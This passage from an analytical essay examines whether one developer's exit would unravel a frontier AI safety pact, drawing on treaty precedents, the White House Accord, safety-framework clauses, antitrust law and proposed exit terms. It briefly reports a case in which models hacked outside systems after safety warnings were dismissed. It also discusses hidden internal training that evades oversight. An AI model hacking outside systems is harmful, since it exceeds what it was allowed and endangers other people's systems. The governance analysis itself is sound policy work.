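If the remaining members would be worse off carrying on, they should release everyone from the commitment. This can be legally difficult because, unless the treaty has its own rule, Articles 54 and 57 of the Vienna Convention require the consent of all the parties to end or suspend it, and the leaver is still a party until its exit takes effect. It could therefore keep the others bound during its notice period. Article 58 partly solves this by letting some of the parties suspend a treaty among themselves, provided the treaty does not prohibit it and the suspension does not harm the other parties' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. A drafter can avoid the problem by excluding any signatory that has given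 notice from votes on ending or suspending the treaty.

### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty with penalties for outsiders. To take effect, it needed ratification by 11 parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

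Article 4, which the parties strengthened in 1990, required members to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members later banned imports from non-parties of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that withdraws becomes a non-party, so the same bans apply to it without any new decision. Members can exempt a non-party that they find to be complying with the limits, so a country that leaves but keeps to the limits can avoid the bans.

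Several features made the threat believable. Members had agreed to the bans in advance, so they didn't need to negotiate a punishment during a crisis. The bans also protected members' own industries, because without them production could have moved to countries with no limits. Most importantly, the high threshold ensured that the bans covered most of the world market from the start. An outsider lost its main suppliers and customers, and each new member made the bans more costly to outsiders.

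Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol, and none has left. Barrett gives the trade measures much of the credit, but countries had other reasons to join. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs, and substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be cheaper than many had feared. Because no country has left, the bans have never been tested in the hardest case, a large member's departure.

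Companies can't easily copy this design. Competitors that jointly refuse to deal with a former member may break competition law, so a government or the pact's major customers would have to impose the penalty.

### Terms of return

Many members that leave a pact later return, so the pact should set the terms of their return in advance. Otherwise a returning member can bargain for terms it didn't have before it left. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 over the ban on commercial whaling and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it from the ban. A clause that readmits former members only on the terms that apply to everyone else would prevent this.

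Letting a former member rejoin at any time restores its contribution soonest. The United States' return to the Paris Agreement took 30 days. However, this also lets a signatory leave for an expensive year and return afterward. A waiting period prevents that but leaves the pact without the member's contribution in the meantime. The members should be able to waive the waiting period if the pact would otherwise lapse.

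They can also make return conditional on catching up. In the six-firm model, a firm that spends two years outside saves 14, so a charge of 14 removes its profit. The other five firms lose a total of 30 in that time, but charging the full 30 might keep the firm out permanently. The charge may also fall on a new government or new managers who opposed the exit, and paying in instalments would make it easier for them to return.

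When the United States rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2023, it planned to pay about $619 million in contributions it had withheld while still a member. Two years later it announced that it would leave again, effective 31 December 2026. The repayment condition therefore helped to recover the debt but didn't secure lasting membership.

### Signs that the response is failing

One warning sign is that members who used to speak for themselves now let the chair speak for them, or refuse to restate their commitment. Another is that members stay but stop meeting their obligations, as Italy did when it released the Libyan suspect.

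The reasons given in further notices need more careful reading, because a notice is stronger evidence of a cascade if it repeats an earlier leaver's demand or cites that leaver's departure. Venezuela was leaving the International Criminal Court by July 2026, two months after Hungary's reversal, according to Euronews' *Venezuela kilép a Nemzetközi Büntetőbíróságból* (2026). But it accused the Court of geographical bias, which was not Hungary's complaint.

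The clearest sign is that the members have weakened the rules without gaining any signatories, as happened in the banking alliance. Members can guard against this by recording which signatory each concession is meant to keep and making the old rule return automatically if that signatory leaves.

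## Whether one frontier developer's exit would bring down an AI safety pact

As of December 2026, frontier developers appear to have no threshold-triggered pact in force. Six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, but it has no known threshold. Anthropic has said it expects to slow down if its rivals verifiably do. Several developers can relax their safety policies if a rival doesn't match them, so one company's retreat could lead others to retreat even without a pact.

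### Offers to pause if others do

The campaign Stop the AI Race asks each major lab to commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same. A single refusal blocks the pause, as in the strictest version of Tabarrok's dike. If one lab later resumed work for any reason, the same condition would no longer require the others to pause.

Anthropic has come close to accepting such a condition. In 2026 its Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the company said in the essay that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

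That is a forecast of what Anthropic would do, not a promise. It doesn't specify how many developers must stop or which ones count as near the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged in the same essay that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

Even if every lab offered to pause once the others did, none would have to stop, because they could all keep their word by carrying on together. Someone would have to count the signatures and announce the day everyone's obligation begins, and nobody does that for the developers yet. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Such a body could also count the signatures.

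*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes three steps and distinguishes more clearly between what the company will do alone and what depends on others.

| Step | Who has to act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators get ongoing, employee-like access to a developer | Each company can act alone | Anthropic has committed to it and begun |
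| Developers in democracies agree safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Several companies, with government help on the legal obstacles | No agreement on pace |
| Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate | Governments | The United States and China have taken steps towards an incident hotline |

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed the call to slow down. That support doesn't bind them to any particular limit, and Anthropic's only commitment that doesn't depend on its rivals is the one on evaluators. Anthropic could still drop that commitment, but another company's withdrawal would not release Anthropic from it.

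Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic has taken voluntary first steps towards these and hopes to formalise them over time. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. This is somewhat at odds with the Institute's conditional offer. A rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic would probably do better to ask for a limit on pace than for a full stop.

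A May 2026 proposal calls for a conditional pledge by individual researchers instead of companies. A pledge with hundreds of signatories would rarely depend on one person, and no company could end it by changing its own policy. But a researcher could leave by going back to work, and an employer could replace a few who refused to work. The threshold would therefore have to require enough people with hard-to-replace skills as well as enough signatories overall.

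### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

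Mascellino's account of the terms mentions no threshold, minimum stay, notice period or exit clause. The Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, doesn't mention any of these either. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text leaves open turning the steps into law. Trump called it "morally binding". A company could apparently leave just by announcing its exit, as the insurers did when they left their alliance.

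The signatories have since agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

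If one company left this accord, few others would probably follow. If Meta dismissed its auditor, Google's auditor would cost no more and be just as useful to Google. The signatories haven't agreed to train smaller models or release them later, so a company that leaves gains little over those that stay.

Quiet non-compliance is a bigger danger than an exit. A company can hire an auditor on time and then give it little access, and outsiders may not be able to tell. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. If the signatories disagree about whether the accord is a first step or sufficient, some may do the minimum and believe they have complied.

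All six companies are also American and made their promises to the same president. If the White House lost interest, they could all stop complying at about the same time without reacting to one another. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the commitment as a path to self-regulation but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

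### How safety policies can spread a retreat

Developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some of these frameworks depend on what rivals do.

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt the measures described there only if other developers adopted similar ones.

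Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It dropped its general promise to hold back more capable models until the required safeguards were ready, but kept a commitment to delay development in some cases where it has a significant lead.

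A commitment that depends on having a lead can stop applying without anyone changing the policy. Suppose Anthropic is ahead and is delaying a model for safety reasons. If a rival leaves a pact, trains faster and catches up, Anthropic loses its lead and is no longer committed to waiting.

Clauses that let companies weaken their safeguards when a rival does can have an even faster effect, because one company's cut can release all the others at once rather than one after another. Suppose six companies' safeguards each score 100 on some scale, and one company cuts its own to 40. If the other five may match the weakest rival, they can all drop to 40. If their policies let them close only half the gap, so that they remain more protective than that rival, they can drop to 70.

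These clauses have some justification, because a developer that withholds a dangerous capability protects few people if anyone can get it from a less careful rival. But each developer decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, just as each naval power decided for itself whether it needed more ships under the London treaty. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment publicly at least lets others dispute its reasons. A pact would need to go further and have an independent evaluator decide whether safeguards are comparable while the pact is in force.

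### The case for a cascade

A pact to limit the pace of AI progress is much more vulnerable to a member's exit than an accord on auditing, because what a company loses by holding back depends on what its rivals do. Each departure from a pact of only six members also removes a large part of the group. In its essay, Anthropic warned that a pause by one company alone would change which company leads without giving society more time to deliberate.

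The most important uncertainty is probably how long the leaver's advantage would last. If the others could catch up within a few months, they might wait to see whether the leaver rejoined. But Amodei argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its next generation. A company that leaves and trains a better model could use that model to speed up its own research, so its lead might grow. At the pace used in the notice calculation, the others would have good reason to respond at once rather than wait for proof that they had fallen behind.

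Members are even more likely to respond quickly because defection can be hidden. Outsiders can test a released model, but a developer can train another and use it internally for months. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The case suggests that a company's rivals may learn about important decisions long after its managers make them, although it didn't involve a breach of a pact. A member that suspects a rival of secret training may start its own, and the pact could stop restraining its members before anyone gives notice.

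Developers outside the pact add to the pressure on members to leave. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the White House accord, and neither did any Chinese company. If an outsider catches up with the members, the pact still holds every member back but protects the public less. One of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause is to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, so even a strong supporter of slowing down might not accept a limit that such states ignore.

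The money at stake is also far larger than in the earlier examples. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. If leaving the pact gave OpenAI a lead that raised its valuation by 1 per cent, the gain would be about $14 billion, almost half of what it wanted to raise. Few companies would put up a deposit of that size, and a much smaller one would hardly affect the decision to leave.

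### Why the others might stay

Developers compete for staff as well as customers. Amodei describes asking recruits who were attracted by one of Anthropic's safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits had done this, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that left a safety pact could lose recruits to those that stayed. However, Anthropic benefits from this account, and some researchers would rather work wherever the most capable models are.

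State law would keep some obligations in place after a developer left the pact. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will matter well beyond the state. Under the law, developers can weaken their published policies, but they must do so publicly and cannot ignore the policies in force. The law sets no limit on the pace of development, so it would support a pact on auditing more than a pact on speed.

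Embedded evaluators address the fear of secret training more directly. A team with employee-like access can see a company's training runs before a model is released, so the other members need not assume that the company is training in secret. If the company expels its evaluators, that itself warns them. A company can't be reassured about a rival that nobody is inspecting, so the pact should not take effect until evaluators are working at every signatory.

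The developers also share an interest in avoiding a disaster, and some have said so even though it might cost them money. Basu reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus for investors, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed a share offering until the company could make confident safety decisions.

How much the risk of a disaster deters a company from leaving the pact depends on how much it thinks leaving would add to that risk. Suppose a company worth $1.4 trillion expects that the lead it gained by leaving would raise its value by a tenth, to $1.54 trillion. If leaving also added a 9 per cent chance of a disaster that wiped the company out, its expected value would be 0.91 × $1.54 trillion, or about $1.4 trillion, the same as if it had stayed. If the company thought the added risk was below 9 percentage points,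 it would expect to gain by leaving, even if the harm to everyone else would be enormous.

A shared fear of disaster also discourages the first exit more than later ones. If the company that left might cause a disaster anyway, a second company that joins the race adds less to the total risk, so it has less reason to hold back.

If a leading company left a pact that limits the pace of AI development, the pact would probably collapse unless the remaining members had inspectors inside that company and a realistic way to catch up. A smaller company's exit would be less dangerous, as long as the company couldn't quickly build a model beyond the pact's limit.

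### The antitrust problem

An agreement between competitors to stop developing or releasing products is, in form, a restriction of output. American courts treat most such restrictions as illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that courts might treat a coordinated pause the same way.

The risk that one developer's exit would bring down a pact depends on the pact's design. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

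| Design | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one lab's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal pact | The labs promise one another to pause | High, because it may count as a plain restriction of output |

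The terms that make a pact hold, which Felstead names as commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection, would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that the pact exists. A notice of withdrawal shows that the company had been bound. An inspection report shows what it had agreed not to build, and a forfeited deposit shows that its competitors could punish it for producing more. Rivals may also learn from an exit notice when a company plans to resume training, and competitors are not supposed to exchange that kind of information.

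Safety may not work as a defence to an antitrust claim. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding because it thought price competition would make buildings dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic to a pause that responds to test results, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the deal. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

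Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, helps lead the White House task force on AI. That may reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it doesn't protect them from private lawsuits or state attorneys general, whose letters helped break up the insurers' alliance.

The federal antitrust agencies have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants it to cover safety agreements. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at defined thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Under such a law, no company could leave by giving notice. If lawmakers want a voluntary pact instead, they could authorise one and exempt it from antitrust claims.

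Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might also help. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. But its main purpose has been to increase supply, so a court might not accept it as protecting an agreement to hold back development.

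### Exit terms for a six-developer pact

Suppose six developers, A to F, promise not to start a training run above an agreed size until embedded evaluators confirm that their safeguards work. The developers use different amounts of computing power for training, and all the shares given here are invented.

| Developer | Share of the six companies' training compute | Members' share if it alone leaves | Result if the pact is suspended below 75% |
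|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | Suspended |
| B | 26% | 74% | Suspended |
| C | 20% | 80% | Continues |
| D | 12% | 88% | Continues |
| E | 7% | 93% | Continues |
| F | 5% | 95% | Continues |

The following terms would suit such a pact.

1. **Legal form.** Each company signs a separate contract with an independent administrator, and no obligation begins until a statute or a government-sponsored agreement protects the pact from antitrust claims. Separate contracts alone would leave too much legal risk, but they keep commercially sensitive information with the administrator, and they give it something to enforce in court.

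2. **Activation.** The pact takes effect once companies with at least 85 per cent of the group's training compute have signed and have evaluators in place. It could start without D, or without both E and F, so no small company can block it. It couldn't start without A, B or C, any of which could build a large lead from outside.

3. **Right to leave.** After a minimum stay of six months, any company may leave for any reason. An open departure is better than secret training by a company that can't get out. The six months give evaluators time to learn how each company works. A longer minimum would ask companies to commit to a period in which the technology may change beyond recognition.

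4. **Notice.** A leaver gives twelve weeks' notice to the administrator, which publishes the exit date but not the company's plans. This follows the earlier estimate of how long the others need to respond. The signatories review the period every six months. During the notice period the leaver has no vote, doesn't see confidential reports, and may not buy chips or reserve computing power for a run above the limit.

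5. **Changing one's mind.** The leaver may revoke its notice freely during the first six weeks. After that it needs the consent of a majority of the others, because they will have begun to spend money on restarting. A company that revokes starts a new minimum stay, which discourages repeated notices.

6. **Suspension.** The limit on training is suspended when the members' share falls below 75 per cent, and it resumes when the share is back at 85 per cent. Suspension begins on the day the exit takes effect, so the leaver gets no period in which it alone may train freely. The evaluators stay and companies continue to report incidents, because both remain useful when nobody is slowing down.

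7. **A vote to carry on.** The remaining members can cancel a suspension only by a unanimous vote. Unanimity makes continuation possible without letting a company that leaves to free ride count on it.

8. **Outside rivals.** If the evaluators confirm that a developer outside the pact has trained a model above the limit, the limit rises to that model's size for every member. This gives members a way to keep up without leaving. The independent evaluators make the decision, and while the pact is in force the members give up their right under their own frameworks to weaken safeguards because of a rival.

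9. **What a leaver owes.** Evaluators keep their access until they have published a final report on the company's conduct as a member, for up to three months after it leaves. Each company also pays a deposit of 1 per cent of its annual revenue, and loses it if it blocks that report or breaks the rules on notice. The deposit is too small to keep a leading company in the pact, so its purpose is only to make departures orderly.

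10. **Return.** A former member can come back on the terms that apply to everyone, once evaluators confirm that it has stopped any run above the limit. It has to wait three months unless the pact is suspended, in which case the others need it back at once.

The administrator fixes the shares for a year at a time. If it updated them continuously, C could leave with 20 units of computing power and expand to 27 while the others stayed at 80. The members' share would then fall to just under 75 per cent, which would suspend the pact even though nobody else had left. The rule on outside rivals already protects members against C's growth without removing the limit altogether.

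### When the largest developer leaves

If A gave notice, the pact would be left with only 70 per cent of the group's training compute, so everyone would know from the first day that the limit would be suspended in twelve weeks.

1. In weeks 1 and 2, evaluators check whether A has already broken the limit. If it has, the others can begin to restart their own work early.
2. In weeks 3 to 6, the companies bargain. They can change the limit for everyone, but paying A alone to stay would invite B to make the same threat.
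3. At the end of week 6, A loses its free right to revoke. The other five vote on whether to carry on without it.
4. In weeks 7 to 12, if the vote fails, the five prepare to resume training at full speed.
5. At the end of week 12, A leaves and the limit is suspended for all six.

If A wanted to be the only company training without a limit, it gains little, because its rivals are released from the limit on the same day, so it may revoke its notice before week 6. If it wanted the whole pact to end, as Japan did with the naval treaty, the suspension achieves that.

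Any of the five can veto continuation, and B has the strongest reason to do so because it is best placed to compete with A. The limit will probably lapse, while the evaluators remain. The pact also can't restart without A, since the other five together have only 70 per cent and need 85. If A stays away for long, they would do better to negotiate a new agreement with a lower threshold and a looser limit.

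If F also left at this point, its exit would cause no further collapse. But the other four would have only 65 per cent, so a replacement pact would be harder to build.

### When the smallest developer leaves

If F gives notice while the pact is intact, the members keep 95 per cent and the limit remains in force. F gains by leaving because the others continue to restrain themselves and F's deposit is small. Customers or the government could make F's exit more expensive by buying only from companies that have embedded evaluators. The other members shouldn't agree among themselves to cut F off. Nvidia, for example, would take a serious antitrust risk if it joined its customers in refusing to sell F chips.

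F could still weaken the pact from outside. If it trains a model above the limit, the limit rises for everyone, so the smallest of the six would in effect determine how fast the limit rises. With a sixth of A's computing power, F would need about six times as long as A to finish a run of the same size, which gives the others time to persuade it to return.

F's exit also reduces the pact's margin above the threshold. If C then left as well, the remaining members would have exactly 75 per cent, just enough for the pact to continue. After that, the exit of any one of A, B, D or E would suspend it. An administrator should therefore watch C most closely after F leaves.

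If each of the six companies independently has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a year, this pact has a 79 per cent chance of avoiding suspension. Nearly all the risk comes from A and B, because the chance that both stay is only 81 per cent, so allowing more of the small companies to leave without suspending the pact would hardly help.

The companies' risks of leaving wouldn't be independent if all six were American. A new administration could withdraw its support, or Congress could repeal the pact's protection from antitrust claims, and all six would then have to leave at once. The law that authorises the pact should therefore guarantee at least twelve weeks' warning before the protection ends, and should continue to cover what the companies did while it was in force.
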